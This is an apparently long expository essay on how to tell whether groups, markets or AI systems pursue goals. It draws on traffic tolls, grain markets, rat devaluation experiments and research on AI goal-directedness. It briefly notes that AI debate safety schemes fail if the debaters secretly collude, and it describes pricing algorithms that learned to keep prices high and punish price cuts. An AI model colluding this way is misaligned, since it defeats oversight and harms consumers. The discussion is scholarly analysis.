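The tolled network is a designed equilibrium, like Nozick's voucher scheme. If a false report leads drivers to avoid the link, they return until 500 cars are using it and total travel time is again at its minimum. An observer who hadn't noticed the toll booths would have good reason to think the drivers were cooperating.

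To find out whose aim this is, we can change the roads again and see who adapts. Suppose roadworks slow both motorways from 45 minutes to 50. The planner's split now puts 1,000 cars on the link, which gives the lowest possible total travel time, 275,000 minutes. But if the toll stays at 22.5, drivers settle with 1,500 cars on the link, and the total is 276,250 minutes. The number on the link falls to 1,000 only when the city raises the toll to 25.

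The city could also respond to the fumes. On the network without roadworks, a toll of 25 would clear all traffic from the link and leave 2,000 cars on each bridge. The city therefore adapts to total travel time and the residents' health, while the drivers adapt to their own costs.

Kenton and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about thermostats. If someone replaced a room's heater with a cooling unit, the thermostat would still turn the unit on whenever the room got cold, so it isn't an agent by their definition. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the replacement, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. The same holds for many programs that learn from rewards. Training in a changed environment would produce a different policy, but a finished program with a frozen policy doesn't adapt.

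Unlike the parts of a thermostat, drivers on a tolled road have purposes of their own, which the toll doesn't change. The aim of keeping total travel time low comes from the city's traffic office, and including the office in the system doesn't give the drivers that aim.

The test also depends on what the investigator records. If her model leaves out what an agent values, Kenton and colleagues' procedure may identify its direct causes as what the agent values. An investigator who counted cars but never timed a trip could therefore conclude that drivers valued the counts themselves.

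### When a group counts as one agent

The procedure can also mistake several agents for one, which matters for groups. It assigns decisions to the same agent if they respond to the same valued outcome, so it counts a person and a robot helper who both want the person to be satisfied as a single agent. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this is wrong.

Jørgensen and colleagues developed a test for groups that handles some of these cases better. It works in three steps.

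1. Build a detailed model of the members and what each of them responds to.
2. Build a simpler model in which the group is one agent with one utility function, along with a translation between the two models.
3. Change something in the detailed model, make the corresponding change in the simple one, and compare the results. The group counts as a collective agent if the two models agree after every change that the translation covers.

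Two members with exactly the same goal can fail this test. Suppose two friends each get a benefit of 2 if they meet at the good café, 1 if they meet at the bad one and nothing if they miss each other. If both usually go to the bad café, neither gains by going to the good one alone, so they may keep meeting at the bad one. The single-agent model leaves out this possibility, because a single agent choosing for both would always pick the good café. If each friend instead assumed that the other would adapt, both would go to the good café and the pair would pass the test.

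The reverse can happen too, as in a common design for programs that learn from rewards. One part, the *critic*, predicts how much reward each action will bring, and another, the *actor*, takes the action with the highest predicted reward. Training adjusts the critic only to make its predictions accurate and the actor only to follow them. But if an experimenter changes which actions bring a reward, the critic's predictions change and the actor switches to the new best action. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a single agent maximising reward would behave the same way, so the pair has a goal that neither part has separately.

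The city and the drivers resemble this pair as long as the city keeps recalculating the toll. The traffic office works out how much each crossing delays other people, and the drivers respond to the toll. Together they would count as an agent that minimises total travel time, although the drivers alone would not.

### Ruling out a collective agent

A constant utility function fits any behaviour, so every group could count as an agent of some kind. Jørgensen and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring an agent to be *non-trivial*, meaning that there are at least two sets of circumstances in which it responds differently to the same inputs.

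They then prove a result that can rule out a collective agent from facts about its members. A member has an *independent mechanism* if its policy stays the same however the rest of the system works. If all the members have independent mechanisms, the group is not a non-trivial agent. This result assumes that every change in the single-agent model corresponds to a change that someone could make in the detailed model, and that the translation does not merge different inputs into one.

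The proof starts by reproducing any two sets of circumstances from the single-agent model in the detailed model. The members follow the same policies in both sets of circumstances. The group's behaviour is only a summary of theirs, so the group also responds to its inputs in the same way in both. A non-trivial agent would respond differently in at least one pair of circumstances.

The assumption about merged inputs matters because a summary can make fixed behaviour look flexible. Suppose a factory's machines stop for a red lamp and run for a green one, but a model records only whether a lamp is lit. If red lamps become more common, the machines will seem to respond differently to a lit lamp.

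The result applies to Gode and Sunder's random traders, which were programs that drew bids and asks by a fixed rule, regardless of what the other traders did or what the trades led to. If a model keeps each trader's value or cost as a separate input, the traders together can't be a non-trivial agent, however close they came to the largest possible gains.

The proof doesn't apply to drivers, farmers and millers, who change their policies. It also doesn't apply to AI systems that train against each other, which limits one use that Jørgensen and colleagues have in mind. Some safety proposals have two AI systems debate so that each exposes the other's errors, and these proposals fail if the debaters secretly work together. A proof that the debaters can't form a collective agent would be useful, but this one requires each debater to keep the same policy regardless of its opponent's policy and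 what it gains by winning.

### Countries that vote on pollution

Jørgensen and colleagues also tested their account in a simulation with five countries and 1,000 citizens in total. Each country's citizens vote on how much it will pollute. A citizen benefits from her own country's pollution, with diminishing returns, and is harmed by the world's total. Her utility is *aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*², where *q* is her country's pollution, *Q* is the world's, and *a*, *b* and *d* vary between citizens.

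The experimenters reduced many citizens' *a*, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated the new equilibrium among all 1,000 citizens. They then tried to predict each country's pollution by treating the country as one agent with a utility function of the same form. They trained a neural network on 1,000 such changes to predict the country's tastes from its citizens' tastes, and tested it on another 500.

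Each country used one of three voting methods. In Vickrey–Clarke–Groves voting, citizens report their whole utility function, payments make it worthwhile to be honest, and the country picks the level with the highest total utility. In median voting, the country picks the middle level among those citizens ask for. In the third method, a randomly chosen citizen decides for everyone.

| Voting method | Reduction in error | Error if we predict no change | Error of the single-agent model |
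|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 95.0% | 1.254 | 0.062 |
| Median | 88.6% | 1.248 | 0.142 |
| Random dictator | −9.3% | 4.645 | 5.077 |

The first result was bound to be good because the sum of functions of the form *aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*² has the same form, so a country using this method maximises such a function. The remaining error comes from the network's imperfect learning. The median voting result is more informative, because nothing guaranteed that a country would behave like a single agent with this kind of utility.

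The failure under random dictators is harder to interpret. One cause is that a different person decides each time, so the country has no stable preferences. But a model that makes one prediction per country would be very inaccurate anyway, because nobody can foresee who will be chosen. To distinguish unstable goals from chance, the experimenters could have compared the range of predicted outcomes with the actual range, as their definition requires.

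The comparison with "no change" is also a weak test of whether the country has a goal of its own. The detailed model, an equilibrium among 1,000 self-interested citizens, produced the data and would predict it perfectly. The simulation therefore shows that a single agent can be a good summary of a voting country, but not that the country pursues anything beyond the result of applying its voting rule to the citizens' wishes.

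### The market as a candidate

Jørgensen and colleagues name markets as a candidate but don't test one. At first the grain market seems to pass. Farmers and millers trade 60 sacks a day, which gives them the largest possible combined gain, 1,500 coins. When the new mill opens, trade rises to 90 sacks, which is again the number that maximizes their combined gain. A single owner of all the farms and mills would move the same amounts.

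A tax can make the market trade a different amount than a single owner would. Suppose the town charges farmers 5 coins for every sack they sell and shares the money equally among all the traders each evening. The traders as a group get back everything the farmers pay, so a single owner would ignore the tax and still move 60 sacks. But a farmer who sells one more sack pays 5 coins and gets back only a tiny part of them. Purchases match sales when 100 − 2*p* = 3(*p* − 5), so the price rises to 23 coins and trade falls to 54 sacks. The combined gain drops to 1,485 coins a day.

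So the single-agent model works only for some changes. It correctly predicts the effects of shifts in demand or supply, but it fails when an action's consequences for the individual differ from its consequences for the group. It would also fail if traders' wealth affected what they wanted, as in the grain and cheese market, where the response to an offer depended on who owned the goods.

Traffic raises a more serious problem for the account. After any change in road speeds, an imaginary agent that minimised the Beckmann function would put the same number of cars on each road as the drivers do. This would also hold after a toll, if we counted the toll as part of the travel time. Nothing in the definition seems to stop a modeller from adding this function as a variable and declaring the drivers a collective agent whose goal is to minimise a quantity that none of them cares about.

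Jørgensen and colleagues might accept this, since they ascribe agency only where it helps to predict behaviour. But we can already predict the same behaviour from the drivers' wish for a cheap, quick trip. So failing the test is good evidence against a particular collective goal, but passing it doesn't show that the goal is more than a summary of private ones.

### Goals compared with chance

Another approach gives a score instead of a yes or no. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) define *maximum entropy goal-directedness* as how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it pursues a goal than by assuming it acts at random.

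In one example, a mouse is equally likely to see cheese on its left or right, and it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time.

1. For each rate of success from 0 to 100 per cent, find the most random behaviour that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse except how well it does.
2. Choose whichever of these behaviours best predicts the mouse. Here it is the one that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time.
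3. Take the average logarithm of the probabilities that this model gave to what the mouse actually did, which is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Then subtract the same figure for a coin toss, ln 0.5 = −0.69.

The score is 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two directions. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because that is just as unlikely to be an accident. Any outcome the system can't affect scores zero.

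The measure is also lower for easy goals. MacDermott and colleagues placed a program on a grid of 40 squares, next to a cliff, and rewarded it for reaching a target area. The score of the best possible policy fell from 37.8 with one target square to 16.8 with three, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. When many policies do well, success is weaker evidence that a system was trying to succeed. The same reasoning applies to the near-optimal results of random traders and selfish drivers.

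But traffic can score well for a goal that nobody has. Suppose that exactly 2,500 of the 4,000 suburban drivers take the northern road each day, though not always the same ones, and that we treat all their choices as one joint decision. If the goal is "exactly 2,500 cars go north", the most random behaviour that always achieves it is to pick 2,500 drivers by lot, which matches what we see. The score is about 131, meaning that each day's choices are *e*¹³¹ times as likely under this goal as they would be if every driver tossed a coin.

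The serious alternative to a collective goal is that each driver wants a quick trip. This is very strong evidence against the drivers choosing at random, but nobody thought they were.

MacDermott and colleagues also acknowledge that the score depends heavily on which outcomes we consider, and that any completely predictable system gets the maximum score if we let its "goal" be to perform the actions it performs. They add that the measure covers only the circumstances in which we watched the system, and suggest that changing those circumstances, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate true goals from ones that merely happen to fit.

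### Goals compared with equilibria

A better test compares the goal with a specific rival explanation. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) did this for a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. One explanation treats the triangle as a *device*, which looks up its next move in a table, based on its last move and what is in front of it. The other treats it as an *agent* heading for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. Starting from even odds, the researchers used Bayes' rule to calculate how strongly each path favoured one explanation over the other.

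When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device was over 200 million times as likely as the agent. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent was about 940 times as likely as the device. The agent was also more likely when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although the shortest path took 36.

The device explanation again fit better when the triangle followed the walls. Orseau and colleagues remark that a simple rule for turning explains the path, though one might be tempted to say the triangle wanted to avoid walls. Their comparison doesn't quite test that, because the only goals they allowed were the four balloons. An investigator who leaves the right goal off the list will tend to conclude that the system is a device. Comparing a goal only with chance tends to produce the opposite error.

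If a group seems to act on a collective goal, the natural alternative explanation is an equilibrium among members who pursue their own ends. For the Braess network, the two explanations lead to these predictions about the number of cars on the link.

| Circumstances | If the group minimises total travel time | If each driver minimises her own cost |
|---|---|---|
| No toll | 500 | 4,000 |
| Toll of 22.5 | 500 | 500 |
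| Roadworks, toll still 22.5 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Roadworks, toll raised to 25 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Suppose an investigator arrives after the city has introduced the toll of 22.5, stops 200 drivers at random and finds that 25 of them used the link. The equilibrium predicts the same share of drivers on the link as a group goal of minimising total travel time, so neither her sample nor a larger one would favour one explanation over the other. Her result is about ten billion times as likely under either explanation as it would be if drivers chose among the three routes at random.

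During the roadworks, before the city changes the toll, she stops another 200 drivers and finds that 75 used the link. Each driver had a 37.5 per cent chance of using it under the equilibrium explanation and a 25 per cent chance under the collective-goal explanation. The result is therefore (0.375/0.25)⁷⁵ × (0.625/0.75)¹²⁵, or about 2,000, times as likely under the equilibrium explanation. If she began with even odds, they are now about 2,000 to one in favour of the equilibrium. She has learned more from this one well-chosen change than she could have from any number of days watching the tolled network in its usual state.

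### The eye of the beholder

All these methods depend on the investigator's choices. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score shows only how well a system fits the model someone chose for it.

Some of their examples concern goals that are out of reach. If a mouse looks for cheese where there is none, wandering at random works as well as any other strategy. If a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes, its choices make no difference. The score is zero in both cases, and Rajcic and Søgaard object that zero is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviour counts as equally goal-directed. But MacDermott and colleagues present the score as a measure of evidence, and they note that a lack of evidence doesn't mean a lack of goals. An experimenter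 can test whether the mouse is after cheese by putting some back.

Their question about how precisely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese or any food, and it may want to eat it now or keep it for later. Each added detail gives another candidate goal. The candidates for the grain market include a price of 20 coins and the largest combined gain. An experiment can usually separate two candidates. The new mill ruled out the price of 20, and the shared tax ruled out the combined gain. But the list of candidates has no end, so these experiments can only eliminate goals one at a time and can't prove that a remaining one is correct.

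Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that the usual models have trouble with several agents. If two mice race for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on how the other decides, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is less of a problem for traffic, because with 4,000 drivers no single driver matters much to the others, and minimising the Beckmann function gives the equilibrium directly. It is more serious when a few rivals try to outguess one another.

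Defenders of these methods already accept much of the general objection. Orseau and colleagues describe their probabilities as subjective and dependent on the observer's prior knowledge. Kenton and colleagues say that what counts as a decision depends on which variables a model includes. But the observer's choice of question doesn't determine the answer. If 1,500 cars use the link during the roadworks, everyone who compares the two predictions in the table should favour the same one.

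Rajcic and Søgaard are willing to treat such measures as practical tools, as long as people state their assumptions and use them in suitable settings. They would rather watch how AI systems behave in realistic simulations, without assuming any goals. That is a sensible way to find dangerous behaviour, but someone still has to decide what to simulate and record. They also concede that people may later use AI systems in ways today's simulations don't cover.

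The objection is strongest when two explanations predict the same result after every change an investigator can make. Suppose she can alter the roads but not the toll, and the city recalculates the toll overnight whenever she does. Every morning the traffic settles at the lowest possible total travel time, just as it would if the drivers were working together to minimize it. To tell the two explanations apart, she would have to control the toll or look for the calculation in the traffic office.

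## Representing the outcome

The traffic office tracks total travel time and sets the toll to minimize it, but the drivers who pay the toll don't track it. Perhaps, then, a group pursues an outcome only if something in the group represents that outcome and guides what the members do.

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit define an agent as something with states that represent its surroundings, as beliefs do, and states that set its goals, as desires do. Its organisation makes it act on those goals in the light of its beliefs.

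Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, gives the example of a simple robot that sets fallen glasses, cups and bottles upright on a table. When its sensors detect one lying on its side, the robot rolls up to it, grips it and lifts it. It may misjudge where a bottle is in bad light, or knock a glass off the table. These count as failures because they frustrate a goal the robot has. A sunflower keeps facing the sun, but Pettit doesn't count it as an agent because it only has to cope with the sun's changing angle.

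An agent should keep pursuing its goal when its surroundings change (*situational robustness*) and when its own parts change (*internal robustness*). The robot can deal with a taller bottle or one at the far end of the table, and it would carry on after a mechanic replaced a wheel. Similarly, a company carries on after its director retires.

The grain market is robust in both ways. Its price settles from any starting point, and still settles when a farmer's daughter takes over his stall. If the market isn't an agent, it must be because it lacks the right representations or the organisation to act on them.

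### Companies and bond markets

People often talk about what the bond market fears or wants. Moen (2023) explains in *Groups as fictional agents* that Pettit accepts this is only a metaphor. It sums up what many separate investors expect and want, and nobody has organised them to form a common view or act on one.

A company has procedures for setting its goals and for changing its plans when circumstances change, and it has people with the authority to speak for it. When the board announces that the company will stop selling grain, the announcement makes this the company's policy, and the staff act on it even if they care only about their wages. States work similarly through governments and officials. But an investor who announced that the bond market had decided to accept lower returns would only be making a prediction.

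Pettit's condition for a group agent is stricter than a collective goal requires. He describes strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child. They act together, but he doesn't call them a group agent, because they have no procedure for settling what they would do if the child were on a crumbling cliff instead. They still have a collective goal for those few minutes, because each of them knows the chain is meant to reach the child and joins it for that reason.

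Pettit counts ant colonies and beehives as agents, although no ant or bee intends what the colony does. He denies that people could form an agent in this way, because we hold people responsible for whatever they contribute to a group's purpose. This argument seems weak. A farmer is responsible for the price he asks for his grain, even if he neither knows nor intends its effect on the market. A better reason to deny that a market is an agent is that it has no organised way to set and pursue a target.

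### Whether organised groups are fictions

List and Pettit argue that some organised groups really are agents, partly because a group can't always adopt its members' opinions as its own. Suppose three traders own a company and vote on whether to build a granary.

| | The harvest will fail | If it fails, we should build | We should build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
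| Clara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each trader's opinions are consistent, but the majority opinions contradict one another. If the company votes on the first two questions and draws the conclusion from those votes, it builds the granary. If it votes only on the last question, it doesn't. List and Pettit infer that a group with a procedure for avoiding such contradictions forms its own judgments, which we can't attribute to its members.

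Moen replies that individuals are still in control, because whoever chooses the questions can choose the result, and members can misreport what they think. If the company votes on the first two questions, Ben can stop the granary by claiming that the harvest won't fail. His vote and Clara's make a majority, so the company no longer has a case for building. We can explain this by what Ben believes and wants. Moen holds that we should attribute no more mind to a system than we need to explain its behaviour, so he treats group agents as useful fictions. Scholars of international relations, for example, often model countries as agents without believing that countries have minds.

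Moen is probably right that individuals do all the reasoning. But a company differs from a market even if neither has a mind. We have to mention the granary to explain Ben's vote, because he is trying to influence what the company does, whereas we can explain a farmer's asking price by mentioning only his own takings. A collective goal may therefore require only that members represent an outcome for the group and act together on it, without the group having a mind of its own.

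### Information and targets

A thermometer and a thermostat's dial both represent a room's temperature, but the thermometer shows the current temperature and the dial sets a target. If the thermometer reads 18 when the room is at 20, we fix the thermometer. If the dial is set to 20 when the room is at 18, the furnace heats the room. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, similarly distinguish belief-like representations, which concern what is probable, from desire-like ones, which concern what is valuable.

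Prices carry a lot of information. Hayek's 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* gives the example of tin. When tin becomes scarcer, its price rises and people worldwide use less of it, without having to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. In the grain market, a price of 30 coins could result from the new mill opening, or from a bad harvest cutting supply from 3*p* to 4*p*/3 while demand stays the same. Either way, a miller learns that he should use grain sparingly. But nobody can learn from the price what it ought to be, and the market has no single ranking of goals from which to work that out.

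The two kinds of representation are even easier to tell apart in a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if a certain event happens. Suppose a contract pays 100 coins if a sack of grain costs more than 25 coins at midsummer. If it trades at 30 coins, the traders collectively put the chance at roughly 30 per cent. The contract's price gives information about the future price of grain, but the market has no goal of pushing grain above 25 coins or keeping it below. Someone who held many contracts might buy up grain to make them pay out, but that would be his own goal, and whoever sold him the contracts would want the opposite.

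Unsold sacks lead farmers to cut their prices, much as a cold room leads a thermostat to start the furnace, and the surplus carries information about how far the price is from equilibrium. Someone could cite this as evidence that the market has a goal. But a thermostat also has a dial, and turning it makes the same furnace bring the same room to a different temperature. The grain market has no such separate setting. To move its equilibrium, someone has to change what people want, what they can supply or the terms on which they trade.

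A central bank with an inflation target does have such a setting. The British government sets and publishes a target of 2 per cent a year for the Bank of England, and a committee at the Bank votes on interest rates to meet it. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor has to write an open letter explaining why and what the Bank is doing about it. No one has a similar duty to explain a grain price of 25 coins.

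Suppose a central bank sets its interest rate 2 points above inflation, and adds half a point for each point by which inflation exceeds the target. With inflation at 3 per cent and a target of 2, the rate is 5.5 per cent. If the government raises the target to 3, the rate falls to 5 per cent at the next meeting, although nothing else in the economy has changed. The target belongs to the bank, not to the shops and firms whose prices make up the inflation figure, which respond to interest rates for their own reasons.

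Publishing a target doesn't prove that anyone pursues it. A central bank could announce a 2 per cent inflation target and then set interest rates to help the government win elections. We need to know whether the target guides how the bank sets rates.

### The rats and the spoiled food

Psychologists have the same problem with animals. A rat may press a lever because it wants food and has learned that pressing brings it, or because past rewards have made pressing a habit. According to *GOALIATH*, which proposes a theory of goal-directed behaviour, Heyes and Dickinson count an action as goal-directed only if there is evidence that the animal knows what the action leads to and wants that outcome.

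Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, found a way to test this, now known as *outcome devaluation*.

1. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food. The rats also received a second food, which didn't depend on pressing.
2. They gave the rats an aversion to one of the foods. For the experimental group it was the food they had worked for, and for the control group it was the other one.
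3. They let the rats press the lever again, but now it produced no food at all.

The rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the control group. This happened whether the rats had received the two foods on separate days or alternately within each session.

The third step matters because a rat that received the spoiled food for pressing could have learned that pressing was no longer worthwhile. Without any food, it had to rely on its existing knowledge that the lever had led to a food it now disliked. The control group shows that the drop didn't come merely from an aversion to some food. A later test confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong.

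A rat acting from habit keeps pressing in this test, as *The three principles of action* explains. Rats are more likely to stop if pressing faster brought them more food during training than if it made little difference. Researchers still use the method. In the experiment in *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, for example, each rat learned to work for both food pellets and a sugar solution before the experimenters spoiled one of them.

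Later experiments complicated the result. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes earlier studies in which rats became ill once after drinking sugar solution. The rats pressed less for it only if they had tasted it again since the illness and so learned that they no longer liked it. Robert Rescorla, however, found that rats pressed less even without tasting it again.

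Balleine and colleagues trained rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar solution. After a single illness, the rats performed less of the second action but not of the first. In another experiment, tasting the solution again reduced the first action but had no effect on the second. Balleine and colleagues conclude that actions close to the reward depend partly on a simpler process, in which cues linked to the food attract the animal less, while earlier actions depend on what the animal has learned about the food's value. A drop in the action closest to the reward is therefore weaker evidence than a drop in an earlier one that the animal represents the outcome as a goal.

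### Devaluing a group's outcome

The equivalent experiment on a group would make the outcome worthless to the group while leaving each member's private reasons for acting unchanged. The investigator would then have to observe what members did before they learned anything new from experience.

For example, a client might tell the foreman of a building crew on an hourly wage that he no longer wants the east wall. The crew stops work on it immediately, even though everyone's pay stays the same. As a control, the client could tell the foreman of a second crew, which is also building a wall, that he no longer wants a shed on another site. If that crew also stopped work on its wall, the crews would be responding to bad news in general and not to the loss of a particular outcome.

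The experiment is much harder to run on a market. To make grain at 20 coins worth less, we would have to make it worth less to the millers or farmers, which also changes their private reasons. Suppose the grain gets damp, and millers now want only 60 − 2*p* sacks. The price falls to 12 coins and trade drops from 60 sacks to 36. Each miller wants less grain because it is damp, but the drop in trade could be mistaken for the market putting less effort into a goal that had lost its value.

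Looking for a response before anyone had tried the damp grain would not help either. Traders look ahead, so news of the damp could lower the price before any miller had bought a sack. That would only confirm that the traders can represent outcomes.

Withholding the outcome while the market operates is also hard. An experimenter can disconnect a lever from the food, but a market's price arises from the trading itself, and traders learn something from every deal. The nearest equivalent would be to collect everyone's next offers in sealed envelopes before trading resumed.

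A laboratory market could avoid some of these problems. Suppose an experimenter gives many traders values and costs that lead to a price of 30 coins, and promises them all a shared bonus if the average price is 20. No single trader can noticeably change the average, so traders who think only of themselves will ignore the bonus. If the traders still keep the price at 20, the experimenter cancels the bonus and collects their next sealed offers. If those offers move immediately towards 30, that would be good evidence that the group had been aiming for 20 to get the bonus. In a control session, the experimenter would cancel an equally large bonus that had never depended on the price.

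Nobody in the ordinary grain market is trying to hold the price at 20, so there is nothing to cancel. The experiment can show what a group is working for only if the group already does something that its members' private interests don't explain.

### The case against representations

Behaviourists thought that psychology should do without such notions. *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice* recounts that they rejected "goal" and "intention" as unscientific. One reason is that we can't see a goal. If we infer it from behaviour and then use it to explain the same behaviour, we have explained nothing. On this view, it is better to record what an animal did and what followed. Even *GOALIATH* suggests that definitions like Heyes and Dickinson's include unnecessary theoretical assumptions.

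In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so a robot that keeps checking its surroundings doesn't need an inner copy of them. The ants that carry a load through a maze fit his argument, since they get it out without a map.

Outcome devaluation is a problem for the simplest behaviourist account, in which rewards strengthen the habit of pressing the lever. Both groups had received the same rewards for pressing, yet one group pressed less. A behaviourist could reply that the rats also had a history with the food, and that links between lever, food and illness explain the result. But saying that a rat can combine these links before it presses the lever again is close to saying that it represents the outcome.

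The charge of circularity is stronger against claims about markets. If the only evidence that a market represents a price of 20 is that the price returns to 20, the representation explains nothing. This objection doesn't apply to the bank's target or the builders' blueprint, because we can read them before we see what the group does.

### The world-model theorem

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) gave a mathematical answer to Brooks for machines. In *General agents contain world models*, they proved that an agent that can reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a *world model*, by which they mean an estimate, for every situation and action, of how likely each next situation is.

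Their proof shows how to extract this estimate by giving the agent either-or goals and watching what it does first. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door that opens with probability 0.7. We don't know the probability, but we want to find out whether we can infer it from the robot's behaviour.

1. Offer the robot a choice. If it begins by turning left, it succeeds when the door opens at most *r* times in ten pushes. If it begins by turning right, it succeeds when the door opens more than *r* times.
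2. Start with *r* at 6. The door opens more than 6 times with probability 0.65, so a competent robot turns right.
3. Raise *r* to 7. The door now opens at most 7 times with probability 0.62, so the robot turns left.
4. The switch shows that 7 is the typical number of openings in ten pushes, so the probability must be about 0.7.

With more pushes the estimate gets more precise. If the true probability is *P*, the error is at most

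√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

Here *n* is the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle, and *δ* is its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. If *δ* is 0.1, the error for the door is at most about 0.07 when *n* is 100 and 0.02 when *n* is 1,000.

The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can fully observe them and reach any state from any other, and that the transition probabilities never change. The agent must respond to the same history and goal in the same way every time, and its failure rate must stay below the limit for every goal the proof uses. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that failed completely at some goals. The researchers could still recover a fairly accurate model of the environment from these agents, and the model became more accurate as the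 agents learned to handle longer goals.

In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) removed two of the assumptions. His version covers agents that act partly at random, as long as their failure rate is below one half, and agents that can't see everything. He also showed that goals with only two alternatives are enough for agents that don't randomise.

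His proof makes it less clear how much such an agent has to understand. The goals have no deadline, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually push the door often enough. Its only real decision is the first one, which requires knowing the odds. The goals also concern the true state of the environment, which the agent may not be able to see, so it can achieve a goal without ever knowing that it has.

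The theorem has other limits. Richens and colleagues prove that the model is present in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. The term "world model" is also loose, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that even a policy for choosing actions can count as implicitly containing one. Nor does the theorem apply to agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues construct one that chooses perfectly whatever the probabilities are, so nobody could learn the probabilities from its policy. Farmers who cut their prices whenever sacks go unsold may need little more foresight than such an agent has.

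The exemption also separates the theorem from the *good regulator theorem* of 1970, which people sometimes use to find models in all kinds of systems. The older theorem supposedly showed that whatever controls a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that it shows only that, under strong assumptions, the best controller has a fixed response to each state, and that the response could be the same in every state. By that standard, a public granary that sold 50 sacks every market day, regardless of conditions, could count as a model of the grain market.

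The 2025 theorem therefore links flexible behaviour to representing the world, not a goal of one's own. The experimenter supplies the goals and infers the model from the agent's responses to them. Richens and colleagues contrast this with planning, which finds a policy from a model and a goal, and with *inverse reinforcement learning*, which tries to infer the goal from a model and a policy.

An agent in the theorem has to take in a goal and act on it, but it could do this for any goal and still have none when nobody gives it instructions. A market has no way to take in a goal. We can't tell the grain market to reach 25 coins on Thursday and 15 on Friday, though we could ask the traders to arrange it. So the theorem doesn't apply to the market, and even if someone proved that prices contained an excellent model of the harvest, we still wouldn't know whether the market was aiming at anything.

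### Looking for the target itself

Researchers can look for a goal inside an AI system. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, move through grid mazes to a goal square. They trained *probes*, small programs meant to read particular facts from a model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the positions of the model and the goal, and several of the model's planned moves. The model's actions broadly fitted this map.

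In one maze, Arghal and colleagues placed a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves went towards the key. An observer judging by behaviour alone might have wrongly concluded that the model wanted keys, even though it reached the goal in nearly 99 per cent of runs.

A probe that finds the goal's location shows that the model has this information, but not that the model uses it as a target. A spectator with no wish to reach the goal could also know where it is. To find out whether the model uses the location as a target, a researcher would have to change the model's internal representation of the location and see whether the model then headed for the new place.

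The same experiment is often easier to run on a group, because groups tend to write things down. Suppose someone secretly alters the builders' blueprint so that the door is on the north side. The crew builds the door there, and if the usual ladder won't reach, they fetch a longer one. Now suppose someone changes yesterday's grain price on the market board from 20 coins to 25. Some farmers ask for more that morning, but within a few market days the price is back near 20. Altering the blueprint changed what the crew worked towards because it held their target, whereas the board only carried information, and trading corrected the error.

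## Pricing algorithms: equilibrium or agreement

Many pricing programs have no target price written down anywhere. In experiments, some of these programs have settled on prices well above the competitive level, although nobody told them to. Whether such a price is an equilibrium or an agreement matters legally to the sellers who use the programs. In the United States, rivals who agree to fix prices commit a crime, while a high price that each rival finds best for itself is generally lawful.

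### Two programs that learned to charge more

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let two pricing programs compete in a simulated market. The programs used *Q-learning*, a way of learning from rewards by trial and error. They couldn't communicate and started with no knowledge of the market.

Each program could charge one of 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous period, so there were 225 possible situations. For every situation and every price, it kept an estimate of its total profit from then on, with later profit counting for less.

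1. In each period, the program usually charges the price with the highest estimate. Sometimes it picks a price at random, very often at first and hardly ever later on.
2. It then moves the estimate for that price 15 per cent of the way towards the profit it has just made plus 0.95 times the best estimate for the new situation.
3. The session ends when neither program's preferred choices have changed for 100,000 periods. Reaching this point took from about 400,000 periods to several million.

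With a unit cost of 1, the competitive price in this market is about 1.47, and a single owner of both firms would charge about 1.92. The programs nearly always ended up charging more than the competitive price. Their profits were 70 to 90 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, depending on the learning settings, and 85 per cent in the version Calvano and colleagues studied most closely. With three sellers the figure was 64 per cent, and with four it was 56.

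The experimenters then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. In sessions where both had settled at 1.78, the other program responded by cutting its own price to about 1.54, whatever the size of the forced cut. Prices usually climbed back within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the first program's future profits by 3 to 4 per cent on average and was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases.

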